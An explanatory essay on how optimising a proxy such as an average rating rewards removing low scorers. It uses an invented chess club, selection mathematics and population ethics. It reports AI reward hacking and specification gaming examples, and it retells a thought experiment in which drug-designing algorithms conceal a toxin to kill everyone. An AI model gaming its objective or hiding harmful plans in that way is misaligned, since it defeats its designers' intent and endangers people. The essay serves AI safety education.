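# How a harmless-sounding objective leads to harm: the example of removing weak opponents

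## The example and the terms it needs

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually have to state what they want as a quantity, such as a score to raise or an error rate to lower. A program then searches for whatever gives the best value. This works well as long as a better value also means a result closer to what people wanted. Sometimes it doesn't, and a program that searches hard is likely to find those cases. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, reports that researchers at the AI company DeepMind had gathered around 60 examples by 2020. The problem also affects schemes that involve no computer, such as breeding programmes and school rankings.

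One version of the problem concerns groups. A group's average can rise because its members get better or because the members with low values are no longer in it. The resulting average may be the same, even though low-scoring members may have been taught in one case and expelled or killed in the other. A small example with game players illustrates this. It is invented and does not describe any actual system, experiment or incident.

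### Ten players and one instruction

Ten players of a board game have ratings of 1000, 1100, 1200 and so on up to 1900. A rating estimates how strongly someone plays. In ordinary chess ratings, the winner of a game gains roughly the points the loser loses, so if the members of a club played only each other, their average rating would stay almost the same even if they all improved together. To avoid this, suppose the players earn their ratings against a fixed set of outside opponents whose strength never changes. A player's rating then goes up only if that player gets stronger.

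The designer wants a higher standard of play and instructs an optimiser to raise the population's average rating in each generation. The ten players start with an average of 1450. Coaching that adds 50 points to every rating would raise the average to 1500. Removing the weakest player, who is rated 1000, would also leave the remaining nine with an average of 1500 before any newcomer arrives, even though no one has learned anything.

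Both steps satisfy the instruction equally well. If the optimiser has any reason to prefer quick or easy steps, removal has the advantage, since coaching ten people takes longer than striking one name from a list. The gain from removal also continues over later generations, and its size depends on who fills the empty places. The optimiser can favour removing weak players without any hostility towards them, simply because their numbers are the lowest in the list.

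"Removing" a player can mean different things. If the players are programs, it means deleting a file, and the designer may be content with that, because programmers who breed game-playing programs discard the weak ones on purpose. In a chess club, it means expelling a member. An optimiser that controls more than the membership list could raise the average rating by killing weak players. The calculation is the same in each case because it uses only the ratings. Removal is a failure if the designer didn't want it, and how bad it is depends on who the players are.

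Eight terms are enough to describe the set-up exactly.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Any process that searches for whatever scores highest on an objective, whether a program, a breeding scheme or an institution | Whatever decides who gets coaching and who leaves |
| Objective | The quantity the optimiser has to raise or lower, exactly as written | The average rating of the players present |
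| Intended goal | What the designer wanted, of which the objective is an incomplete statement | Players who play better than they did |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal | The average rating, in place of the standard of play |
| Population | The set of players, animals, programs, pupils or users that the objective covers | The ten players |
| Generation | One round of scoring, removal and replacement | Rating everyone, taking some out, filling the gaps |
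| Selection | A change in a population's average that comes from who stays and who goes | The rise from 1450 to 1500 when the weakest player leaves |
| Individual improvement | A change in a population's average that comes from members getting better | The rise from 1450 to 1500 when everyone gains 50 points |

In machine learning, the objective is often an explicit formula. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, describes how a human operator specifies an "objective function" that expresses how well a model is doing, and the learning algorithm then changes the model accordingly. A school or a hospital has no such formula, but it can still search for whatever improves a published score, so this report also counts it as an optimiser.

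Selection and individual improvement can happen together. Suppose the optimiser removes the player rated 1000 and coaches the other nine, who gain 10 points each. The average rises 60 points, from 1450 to 1510. Selection accounts for 50 of those points and individual improvement for 10. Someone who saw only the two averages could not work out the split, and might well attribute the rise to coaching.

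The average rating is a proxy in two respects. Each rating stands in for a player's skill, and the average stands in for progress across the whole group. Familiar examples of bad proxies mostly involve a measurement that no longer reflects the thing measured. Krakovna and colleagues give the case of a student who copies another's homework and earns a mark that is poor evidence of what the student knows. Removing weak players, by contrast, leaves every rating accurate. The nine remaining players average 1500 and are as strong as their ratings indicate, so a better test of playing strength would not help. The mistake is to infer that the players have become stronger because those who remain are stronger on average. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, applies to both kinds of proxy.

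Moral philosophers studied the same arithmetic decades ago, with happiness in place of ratings. Average utilitarianism is the family of theories on which the best outcome has the highest average happiness. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) examines a version that takes the average per person at each moment and then adds up the moments. In a world where almost everyone enjoys 1000 units of happiness a year and one person has only 900, this version requires killing that person, because each further moment of their life would lower the average at that moment. It does so even though the person is extremely happy by our standards, since the happiest people today reach only 10 on the same scale. Hurka called this a powerful objection, but only to theories that average in this way. If the average instead covers all the lives ever lived, with happiness summed within each life, killing the person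 lowers the average, because their life still counts and now contains less happiness.

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, makes the general point that removing any below-average number from a set raises the set's average. Grill defends a form of averaging and avoids the objection by counting well-being over a whole lifetime instead of moment by moment. Neither philosopher was writing about game players or machines. A philosopher can reject a theory because it recommends killing happy people, but an optimiser that finds the corresponding step gets a higher score by taking it.

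### Three kinds of failure

Removing the weak players is a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". When the objective is a training reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped it over, which left the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

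Krakovna and colleagues argue that such behaviour comes from a mistake in specifying the task, not from a flaw in the learning algorithm. Someone who is only testing whether an algorithm can find high-scoring solutions might even be pleased with the flipped block. Likewise, an optimiser that removes the weakest of the ten players is working properly, and improving it would not make it start coaching them instead.

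The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the underlying fault goal misspecification, meaning that the goal given is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. Its example uses people's judgement instead of a formula. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

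An incidental side effect is a different kind of failure, in which a system does damage on the way to its goal. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room and may knock over a vase on the way. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would first have to think of the vase. More generally, they argue that an objective about one aspect of a large environment can amount to indifference about everything else in it. *Be Considerate* (2021), a paper on how AI systems might take others into account, cites a harsher example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot going to fetch coffee kills everyone in the coffee shop who stands between it and the counter.

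Removing the weak players differs from breaking the vase because the harm itself raises the score. We can check this by undoing each harm and looking at the score again. If the vase were back on its stand in one piece, the box would still be on the right side of the room. If the customers in the coffee shop were alive again, the robot would still have the coffee. They were obstacles, and the robot would have done just as well in an empty shop. But if the player rated 1000 came back, the average would drop from 1500 to 1450 and the whole gain would be gone.

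So the optimiser scores well by removing players, and the removal is a side effect only from the designer's point of view. The designer wanted better play and assumed the players would stay. Since the objective doesn't mention their staying, their removal fits the usual definition of a side effect, which is a harmful change to something the objective leaves out. But the term can mislead if it suggests an accident that a little care would prevent. A robot can often walk around a vase and do its task almost as well, whereas this optimiser scores 50 points lower if it keeps the weakest player.

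Goal misgeneralisation is a different kind of failure, because it can happen even when the objective is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), describe a system that learns a goal which matches the designer's during training but differs from it in new situations, where the system competently pursues the wrong goal. In the standard example, an agent was trained on a game in which the coin was always in the same place, at the end of the level. When the trainers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), point out that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, but the agent had learned to go to the end of the level.

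A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent still acts competently. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with an expert partner it could follow. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. They classify following the bot as goal misgeneralisation and getting stuck as an ordinary breakdown.

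One of their experiments also involves a population that disappears. An agent earned reward by chopping trees in a small simulated world, where new trees grew faster when more trees were standing. The best strategy was to chop sparingly when trees were scarce. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping more had always earned it more reward, and as it became skilled it usually cleared the whole area. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. Losing the trees lowered the score, so the objective already favored keeping them, and the fault lay in what the agent had learned. In the player example, however, losing the weak players raises the score.

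In a case of goal misgeneralisation, the designer gets the objective right but the system learns a different goal. Suppose the designer rewards the system for coaching the weakest player in the room, and in every training session that player sits at the last table. The system learns to coach whoever sits there. When a new club assigns seats at random, it still coaches well, but it coaches the wrong person. Removing weak players doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because the objective as written rewards it from the first generation onwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the two faults can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

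### A cure for cancer that kills the patients

*Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents a thought experiment with the same form as the player example but much higher stakes. A pharmaceutical company uses machine learning to invent and test new compounds. The algorithms improve until human involvement mostly slows them down, and the company lets them design and run more and more of the experiments. Eventually they receive the goal of "reducing the incidence of cancer". They design a compound that does very well in early tests, and within several years people everywhere are taking it as a preventative. Then a molecular clock built into the compound releases a toxin that kills everyone with even a trace of the compound in their body. The algorithms had found that the surest way to bring cancer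 rates to zero was to kill people before they were old enough to develop the disease.

The incidence of cancer, like an average rating, is computed over a population. It falls if people stay healthy, and it also falls if the people who would have become ill are dead. The company wanted healthy people, but the objective it wrote down was fewer cases. In the player example, the optimiser removes those who already score badly, and it has to leave at least one player, or there is no average to raise. But cancer cases reach their minimum when nobody is left, so the drug kills people who have never been ill.

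Unlike the player example, Wiblin's story also requires concealment and many years of planning. The system predicts that the toxin will work only if nearly everyone takes the drug, so it combines the toxin with a real benefit to encourage people to use it. A reader may doubt that any system would manage this and still accept that "reduce the incidence of cancer" fails to exclude killing people. Only the point about wording applies to the ten players, where removing one player takes no more foresight than sorting a list.

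Wiblin called the case highly simplified and wrote that the worry was more about similar unintended consequences in general than about this drug. Some readers still found it unhelpful. In the blog post *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), Jeff Kaufman quoted it alongside stories about machines that turn the Earth into paperclips or handwritten notes, and said they all seemed "kind of silly". Kaufman complained that each story invites an obvious reply, such as asking why anyone would set things up that way, and that critics then stop listening. Kaufman added in a footnote that 80,000 Hours might be replacing the example.

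The complaint partly applies to the player example too, since anyone who reads the instruction with removal already in mind will ask why the designer did not forbid it. But the designer was thinking about coaching. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the false assumptions behind a badly specified task are seldom deliberate and are more likely to be details the designer didn't think of. They expect more such oversights as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

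## How removal raises an average, and how the wording decides who is removed

Suppose that at the end of each round, the optimiser removes everyone in the club of ten players whose rating is below the current average, and coaches nobody. The average starts at 1450, so it removes the players rated 1000 to 1400 first. The remaining five average 1700, so the players rated 1500 and 1600, who were above average a round earlier, are now below it and go next. The player rated 1700 is exactly average, so they survive that round and leave in the following one. After four rounds, only the player rated 1900 is left.

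For comparison, imagine a second club with the same ten players, where everyone stays and a coach raises every rating by 20 points each round.

| Rounds completed | Players left under removal | Average under removal | Average under training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1450 | 1450 |
| 1 | 5 | 1700 | 1470 |
| 2 | 3 | 1800 | 1490 |
| 3 | 2 | 1850 | 1510 |
| 4 | 1 | 1900 | 1530 |

Removal raises the average by 450 points and training raises it by 80, but nobody in the first club plays better than before. That club used to have three players rated 1700 or more. It now has one, who has no one to play against.

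Removing a player rated z from a group of n players with average rating m changes the average by (m − z)/(n − 1). Removing the weakest of the ten raises the average by 450/9, or 50 points. Removing the player rated 1400 raises it by less than 6 points, and removing the player rated 1900 lowers it by 50. An optimiser that can remove only one player per round therefore starts with the weakest player and works upwards.

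Removal alone can't raise the average above the best player's rating, which is 1900. The training club passes that in its 23rd round and keeps improving. But an optimiser that looks far enough ahead can do better still by removing players first and then training. If it spends four rounds removing players and then coaches the last one at 20 points a round, it stays 370 points ahead of the training club in every later round. Coaching also raises the average more in a small club. A lesson that adds 20 points to one player's rating raises the average of ten players by 2 points and the average of one player by 20. The plan fails only if a lone player can't learn, for instance because people improve mainly by playing one another.

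### Splitting the gain with the Price equation

Biologists have an exact way to separate selection from other sources of change. George Price published it in 1970, and it is now known as the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a player's rating, z̄ is the average rating, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. The number of places a player fills in the next round is w, which is 1 for a player who stays, 0 for one who goes, and 2 for a program that the optimiser keeps and copies once. In biology, w is fitness, the number of offspring. The average of w over everyone who began the round is w̄. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when players with high ratings tend to fill more places. It equals the average of the product wz minus the product of w̄ and z̄. Δz is the change in a player's own rating, or the difference between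 a parent and its offspring, and E means the average over everyone who began the round.

*Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), a paper on the evolution of consciousness, labels the two terms "selection" and "transmission". When the same players carry on from one round to the next, the transmission term measures how much those who stay improve individually.

In the first round of removals, the five players who stay have w = 1 and the five who are removed have w = 0, so w̄ is 0.5. The ratings of those who stay add up to 8500, and dividing by ten gives 850 as the average of w times z. Subtracting 0.5 × 1450 = 725 leaves a covariance of 125. Dividing that by w̄ gives 250, the entire rise from 1450 to 1700. The transmission term is zero because Δz is zero for every player.

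In the training club, by contrast, everyone stays, so w doesn't vary, the covariance is zero, and all 20 points come from the transmission term.

The equation also covers cases in which the players' abilities change. Suppose the five survivors of the first round each get worse by 100 points, perhaps because they have fewer people to practise with. The selection term is still 250 and the transmission term is −100, so the average rises by 150 even though every remaining player has declined. Or suppose a coach gives the five weakest players excellent lessons, and the optimiser then removes them on the basis of their old ratings. Their w is zero, so the lessons don't affect the new average.

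The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, whatever caused them. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to learning algorithms as well as to natural selection. But the equation has no term for newcomers who descend from nobody in the previous round, and their effect on the average can outweigh everything else. If ten players averaging 1450 each gain 20 points and five beginners rated 1000 then join, the club's average drops to about 1313, although every original member has improved. Someone who judged the coaching by the club's average would conclude that it had failed.

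### What the next generation inherits

Many optimisers fill the gaps that removal leaves, and the result then depends on how closely the newcomers resemble the players who stayed. Animal breeders face this question whenever they choose parents for a trait such as milk production. They estimate the answer with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. It equals the selection term in the Price equation, which was 250 in the club's first round. R is the response, or how far the next generation's average lies above the old one. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals, from 0 to 1, that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on.

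If the ratings in a large population of players follow a bell curve around 1450, with a standard deviation of 200, about two-thirds of the players have ratings between 1250 and 1650. The optimiser keeps the top half as parents. The top half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so S is about 160 and the parents average about 1610. If h² is 0.4, an invented figure, the response is about 64 points, and the next generation averages about 1514. In the terms of the Price equation, selection adds 160 points and transmission subtracts 96, because the children of strong players are on average weaker than their parents.

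If skill came entirely from teaching and luck, h² would be 0, and the children of the strongest players would average 1450 again. The optimiser could still raise the average to 1610 by removing half of the new generation, but it would have to do the same in every later generation. *Qualia & Natural Selection* makes the general point that a selected result is no longer stable when transmission effects overwhelm the selection term. A club that expels its weak members and admits strangers is in much the same position, since the strangers' skill doesn't depend on the skill of the members who stayed. This is the worst arrangement for the players, because the removals never end and the gains don't accumulate.

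Programs can be close to the opposite case. An exact copy plays as well as the original, so h² would be 1 if ratings measured strength perfectly. In practice, a high rating after a limited number of games is partly due to luck, which the copies don't inherit.

Even with perfect inheritance, the gains shrink because selection depends on differences between players, and each round reduces those differences. The club's average rose by 250, 100, 50 and 50 points, until only one player was left. Suppose the large population consists of programs, and in each round the optimiser deletes the weaker half and replaces them with exact copies of the rest. The first four rounds add about 160, 95, 75 and 64 points. The first round alone reduces the standard deviation from 200 to about 121. Eventually every program is a copy of the best one in the original population, and the average stops rising.

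Breeding can keep raising the average for longer, because mating reshuffles genes and mutation produces new variants. Still, breeders can reach a selection limit, where the trait stops changing even though they keep selecting for it. Programmers who evolve game-playing programs usually make random changes to the copies, which creates new differences for later rounds of selection.

### Five ways to word the goal

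So far the instruction has been to raise the average rating. A designer who wanted better play could just as naturally have written a different instruction, which would have put a different set of players at risk of removal.

| Objective | Whom the optimiser gains by removing | Whom it gains by keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average rating | Anyone below the average, weakest first | In the end, only the strongest player |
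| Raise the lowest rating | Whoever is weakest at the time | In the end, only the strongest player |
| Raise the total rating | Nobody, if all ratings are above zero | Everyone, and it gains by adding beginners |
| Raise one player's win rate | That player's strongest opponents | The weakest opponent |
| Get one player ranked first | Everyone ranked above that player | Nobody in particular |

Under "raise the lowest rating", removing the player rated 1000 lifts the lowest rating to 1100 at once, as much as 100 points of coaching would. Removing anyone else does nothing, so only the weakest player is at risk. Yet this wording sounds like the kindest of these, because only the weakest player's progress counts and so the coach's time goes to that player. Similarly, a fleet that moves at the pace of its slowest ship speeds up when that ship is removed, and Eurisko, an early AI program, exploited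 this in a war game.

The total rating of the ten players is 14,500, and removing even the weakest would lower it by 1000 points. An optimiser that maximises the total would therefore not remove anyone, but it has a reason to recruit players regardless of skill. Adding fifty beginners rated 400 would raise the total to 34,500 but lower the average to 575.

The safety of weak players under a total also depends on where the scale's zero is. Suppose the club reports each rating as points above or below 1500. The five weakest players then have negative ratings, from −500 to −100, and the club's total is −500. Removing those five raises the total to 1000, so the optimiser now has the same five targets as in the first round of averaging, although the players themselves haven't changed. Moving the zero point doesn't change the order of removal under an average, because the average shifts by the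 same amount as every rating.

The last two objectives concern a single player, and the optimiser may be that player or someone working on the player's behalf. Ordinary chess ratings use a formula from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, which turns a difference in ratings into an expected score:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A is the player's own rating, B is the opponent's, and E is the average number of points per game, with 1 for a win and half a point for a draw, so "win rate" here includes half the draws. For a player rated 1900, E is about 0.99 against an opponent rated 1000 and 0.64 against one rated 1800.

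If the 1900-rated player meets each of the other nine equally often, the player's expected score averages 0.893. Removing the opponent rated 1000 would lower the average to 0.881, because it would remove an almost certain win. Removing the opponent rated 1800 would raise it to 0.925. The optimiser still raises the average by removing the lowest number, but the numbers are now this player's expected scores against each opponent, and the lowest is the score against the strongest opponent. The average is highest when only the opponent rated 1000 remains.

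So the optimiser protects the player whom an average-rating goal would remove first. Removing the player rated 1800 also lowers the club's standard of play, as its average rating falls from 1450 to 1411. The optimiser could also weaken a rival without removing them. If the 1800-rated rival lost 100 points through bad advice or lack of sleep, the expected score against that rival would rise from 0.64 to 0.76.

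The goal of being ranked first has different effects again, because it can be fully achieved. The player rated 1900 is already first and gains nothing by removing anyone. A player rated 1600 could become first by improving more than 300 points or by removing the three players above them. The six players below don't matter either way. But if the goal were to stay first for as long as possible, the leader would have a reason to act against anyone who was catching up.

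### The same objection in moral philosophy

The total-rating goal corresponds to total, or classical, utilitarianism, the view that we should raise the sum of happiness. This usually leads to the same actions as average utilitarianism, but Wolff, a philosopher at University College London, notes that the two differ when the population changes. Executing the relatively miserable can raise average happiness while lowering the total, and creating people with very modest happiness can do the reverse.

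Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that maximising the average allows a person to "kill everyone else if that would make him ecstatic". Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) reprints the passage. Nozick also saw a problem with maximising the total, which requires adding people as long as each one adds more happiness than their presence takes from others.

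The closest match to the four rounds of removal is an example in *Climate change and optimum population* (Greaves, 2017). Some arguments about whether a smaller population would help with climate change implicitly rely on the moment-by-moment averaging that Hurka criticised. Greaves imagines a world with some people at each of the levels 100, 101 and so on up to 110, where everyone stays at the same level for life and even level 100 is an extremely good life. On this way of averaging, it would be better if everyone below 110 died as soon as possible. As in the chess club, people who are above average now can later fall below it, because the average rises as others are removed.

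Greaves objects that these deaths harm the victims and help nobody. Counting them as an improvement therefore violates the strong Pareto principle, which almost all moral philosophers accept. Under this principle, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Letting the victims live would be better for them and no worse for the rest, but it would count as a loss by the momentary average.

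Defenders of averaging mainly reply by using a lifetime average, which covers everyone who has ever lived. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) use lifetime well-being to avoid recommending such killings, and compare complete histories of the world instead of single periods. A chess club could do the equivalent by keeping departed players in the calculation.

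Grill, who calls the objection "Early Death", allows one exception to this reply. If every further moment would make a person's life worse as a whole, an early death does raise the lifetime average. Grill finds it intuitive that the early death would be better in this case, but adds that this doesn't mean anyone should cause it.

Hurka thinks many critics attacked "average utilitarianism" without saying which version they meant. He lists several, among them Nozick and Peter Singer, who claimed that it requires killing people below the average. The lifetime version does not require this, but it can require people to stop having children. Suppose past lives contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and because winter has disappeared, all future lives will contain only 90,000. The best lives today contain 1,000, but every new child would still lower the average, so under this version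 everyone should stop having children and let humanity die out. Similarly, a chess club that counted departed members in its average forever would have no reason to expel anyone, but it would turn away every beginner.

The same arithmetic can also apply within a single life. Hurka considers a theory that scores each life by its average happiness per moment and then averages those scores across lives. According to this theory, someone who has enjoyed 1000 units of happiness a year and can expect 900 a year from now on should die now. The equivalent in chess would be a champion retiring at the first sign of decline to protect a career average.

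Grill tries to keep the advantages of lifetime averaging without making the value of a new life depend on people who died long ago. The proposal averages lifetime well-being within each period and adds up the averages. The result depends on which lives count in which period. If a life counts in every year it lasts, the Early Death problem returns. Grill imagines one person who lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90, and another who could either live to 80 with a well-being of 50 or die at 70 with 48. If the second person lives to 80, the yearly average is 70 for 80 years, for a total of 5600. If they die at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and then 90 for the last ten, when only the happier person is alive, for a total of 5730. The early death raises the total by 130, even though it makes one person worse off and nobody better off. To prevent this, Grill counts each life only in the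 year it begins.

That change stops the optimum from depending on when people die, but the result now depends on when they are born. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies against the Sum of Averages*, object that Grill's view can rank one outcome above another even when the same people exist in both and all of them are worse off in the first. In a constructed example, one generation has two people, with well-being 100 and 20, and the next has nine people at 20. The generational averages are 60 and 20, which add up to 80. If the less happy member of the first generation is instead born into the second, and everyone loses one unit, the averages become 99 and 19, which add up to 118.

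Chess clubs can do this too. If the ten players split into a strong club, rated 1500 to 1900, and a weak one, rated 1000 to 1400, the two averages are 1700 and 1200. Moving the player rated 1500 to the weak club raises both averages by 50 points, although no player has improved or left the game.

Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, find a related fault in choices under risk. In this example, a fair coin toss decides whether Ann will exist, and Bob exists either way. If Ann exists, her well-being is 1 whatever we choose. One option gives Bob 1 if Ann exists and 7 if not, and the other gives him 9 if Ann exists and 1 if not. The second option is better for Bob, because both give him an even chance of 1 but his other possible outcome is 9 instead of 7, and it makes no difference to Ann. But the expected average is 4 under the first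 option and 3 under the second, because Bob's 7 counts in full when he is alone, whereas his 9 is averaged with Ann's 1. A benefit to one person thus moves the average more when fewer people exist, just as coaching moved the club's average most when only one player remained.

Hurka later gave a different reply to the killing objection, one that doesn't depend on how the averaging works. In a 1983 paper, quoted in the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (Philosophy Etc, 2010), he argued that principles about the value of populations were never meant to be the whole of morality. Other principles forbid killing existing people, he said, so we should test a population principle only on cases where the population grows.

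Chappell thinks this misidentifies what is wrong. If the only problem were that killing is forbidden, we would have to regard the deaths themselves as good news and hope for "some well-placed lightning strikes". Most people think the deaths would be bad even if they had natural causes. Chappell therefore prefers the lifetime reply, which holds that an early death usually makes the world worse, whatever its cause. This reply also answers Nozick's worry about killing a person and immediately creating someone equally happy, because the replacement restores the happiness at each moment but not the life that was cut short.

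Few philosophers accept average utilitarianism in any form. Grill names Pressman as a notable exception. Pressman's *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) starts from the observation that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications. Chappell, who isn't an average utilitarian, defends the lifetime average only because a more moderate view would face the same objection about killing.

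The disagreement between Hurka and Chappell has a counterpart in the chess club. The designer could forbid the optimiser from expelling anyone and still score it on the average rating of the players present. If the weakest player then fell ill and stopped coming, the score would rise by 50 points, and helping that player return would lower it again.

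## Why what the objective leaves out gets sacrificed

The club's designer cared about both the average rating and the players, but the optimiser's objective included only the average. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

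The word "often" matters because an optimiser has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its score. It would leave the colour of the clubhouse alone but reduce the number of players, because removing weak players raises the average. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Russell's observation is probably true when a system maximises or minimises something and so drives it to values that would not occur naturally. Things may be different if the system only has to reach a plausible value. A club whose target is an average of at least 1450 has already met it and gains nothing by expelling anyone. But keeping a quantity steady can also be a form of minimisation, as the post's title indicates. An optimiser that has to hold the average as close to 1450 as possible would have a reason to turn away beginners and cancel lessons,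 because new beginners and lessons both change the average.

### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the observation into a theorem. Their model has four parts:

1. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each measures something people value, and people's utility U rises with every one of them.
2. Resources are limited. A function C also rises with every attribute, and only states where C is zero or less are possible. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
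3. The objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it rises with each of those.
4. The optimiser starts from the present state and moves through possible states until the objective approaches its highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value.

The first result is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose one of them is still above its floor. The optimiser can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective covers. That raises the objective, so the process had not settled. The argument works for any optimisation method, even one with no information about whether the omitted attribute matters to anyone.

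Ending at the floor isn't always a disaster, since the floor could be high enough to be acceptable. The second result gives the conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. The first condition is that for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of utility, there is then a floor low enough that optimisation eventually takes people below that level. Compactness is necessary because without it, some incomplete objectives can rise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

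The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource used to increase it. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are each sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero. An optimiser that keeps increasing the same few attributes therefore gains less and less utility from resources that would have produced more if used on other attributes.

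Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The objective covers only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The optimiser first uses the spare capacity and then takes evenly from the two omitted attributes. The total peaks at 20, the best possible, when all four attributes are at 5. But the optimiser can still raise revenue and engagement, so it continues until those two are at about 7.1 each and the others are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the objective has risen throughout, from 4 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell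 found that whichever two attributes the objective included, optimising it eventually led to a loss.

The loss in this example is limited because a negative value also has a positive square, so it uses up capacity. People can become arbitrarily worse off only if lowering an omitted attribute continues to free resources no matter how far it falls.

### Fitting the chess club to the model

We can treat the number of players still in the club as the omitted attribute. If k of the original ten remain and nobody receives coaching, the highest possible average is 1950 − 50k, which is 1450 for ten players, 1700 for five and 1900 for one. Each extra player lowers that maximum by 50 points, so the number of players trades off against the average rating as the model requires. The first result therefore applies, and the process settles only when one player is left. The model assumes continuous attributes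 and the number of players is always whole, but the argument about swapping one attribute for another still holds.

It is less clear that the club satisfies the conditions for the second result. Suppose the designer values each point of average rating at 1 and each player at a fixed amount v. Removing the weakest player gains 50 and loses v. If v is below 50, the designer approves of every removal, as would a programmer who is breeding game-playing programs and wants only the best one. If v is above 50, every removal is a loss. With fixed values like these, the set of good states isn't compact, because there is always one direction in which the designer would be willing to continue forever. The theorem fits better if extra rating points matter less as the average rises, and each player matters at least as much when few are left as when there are many.

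The club can lose at most nine players, so it can't literally become "arbitrarily worse off". How bad it would be to lose all nine depends on whether the players are programs or people.

The model also allows for a harmless period at the start, when the optimiser can improve the attributes in its objective without reducing the others. In the club, that would mean coaching players first and removing them only when coaching brought no further improvement. But nothing requires the optimiser to coach first, and removing players is quicker.

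Economists have studied a milder form of this problem. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI systems. In its model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between qualities that an evaluation covers and qualities that it misses. λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's goal. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ above zero, the result is worse than the best possible one. The agent never puts more effort into the missed qualities than the designer would want, and usually puts in less.

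However, the loss can be small. Suppose a coach has two equally valuable tasks, raising ratings and keeping members happy, and the benefit of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the coach would split the effort equally. If the coach is rewarded only for ratings, weighted at their true value, and λ is 0.5, the coach spends 80% of the effort on ratings and 20% on happiness. The total benefit is about 5% below the best possible, and members are still much better off than with no coach. Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but they compare the outcome with the best possible one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can end up worse off than they started.

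Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows when agents use many tools, because pairs of tools can interact badly. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero. This result depends on their assumption that a constant fraction of the pairs adds a quality that evaluators have to check separately.

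### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart proposed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the later, more familiar wording, about measures that become targets, to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. In the chess club, the regularity is that the average goes up when members learn. It holds as long as nobody tries to control the average by changing the membership.

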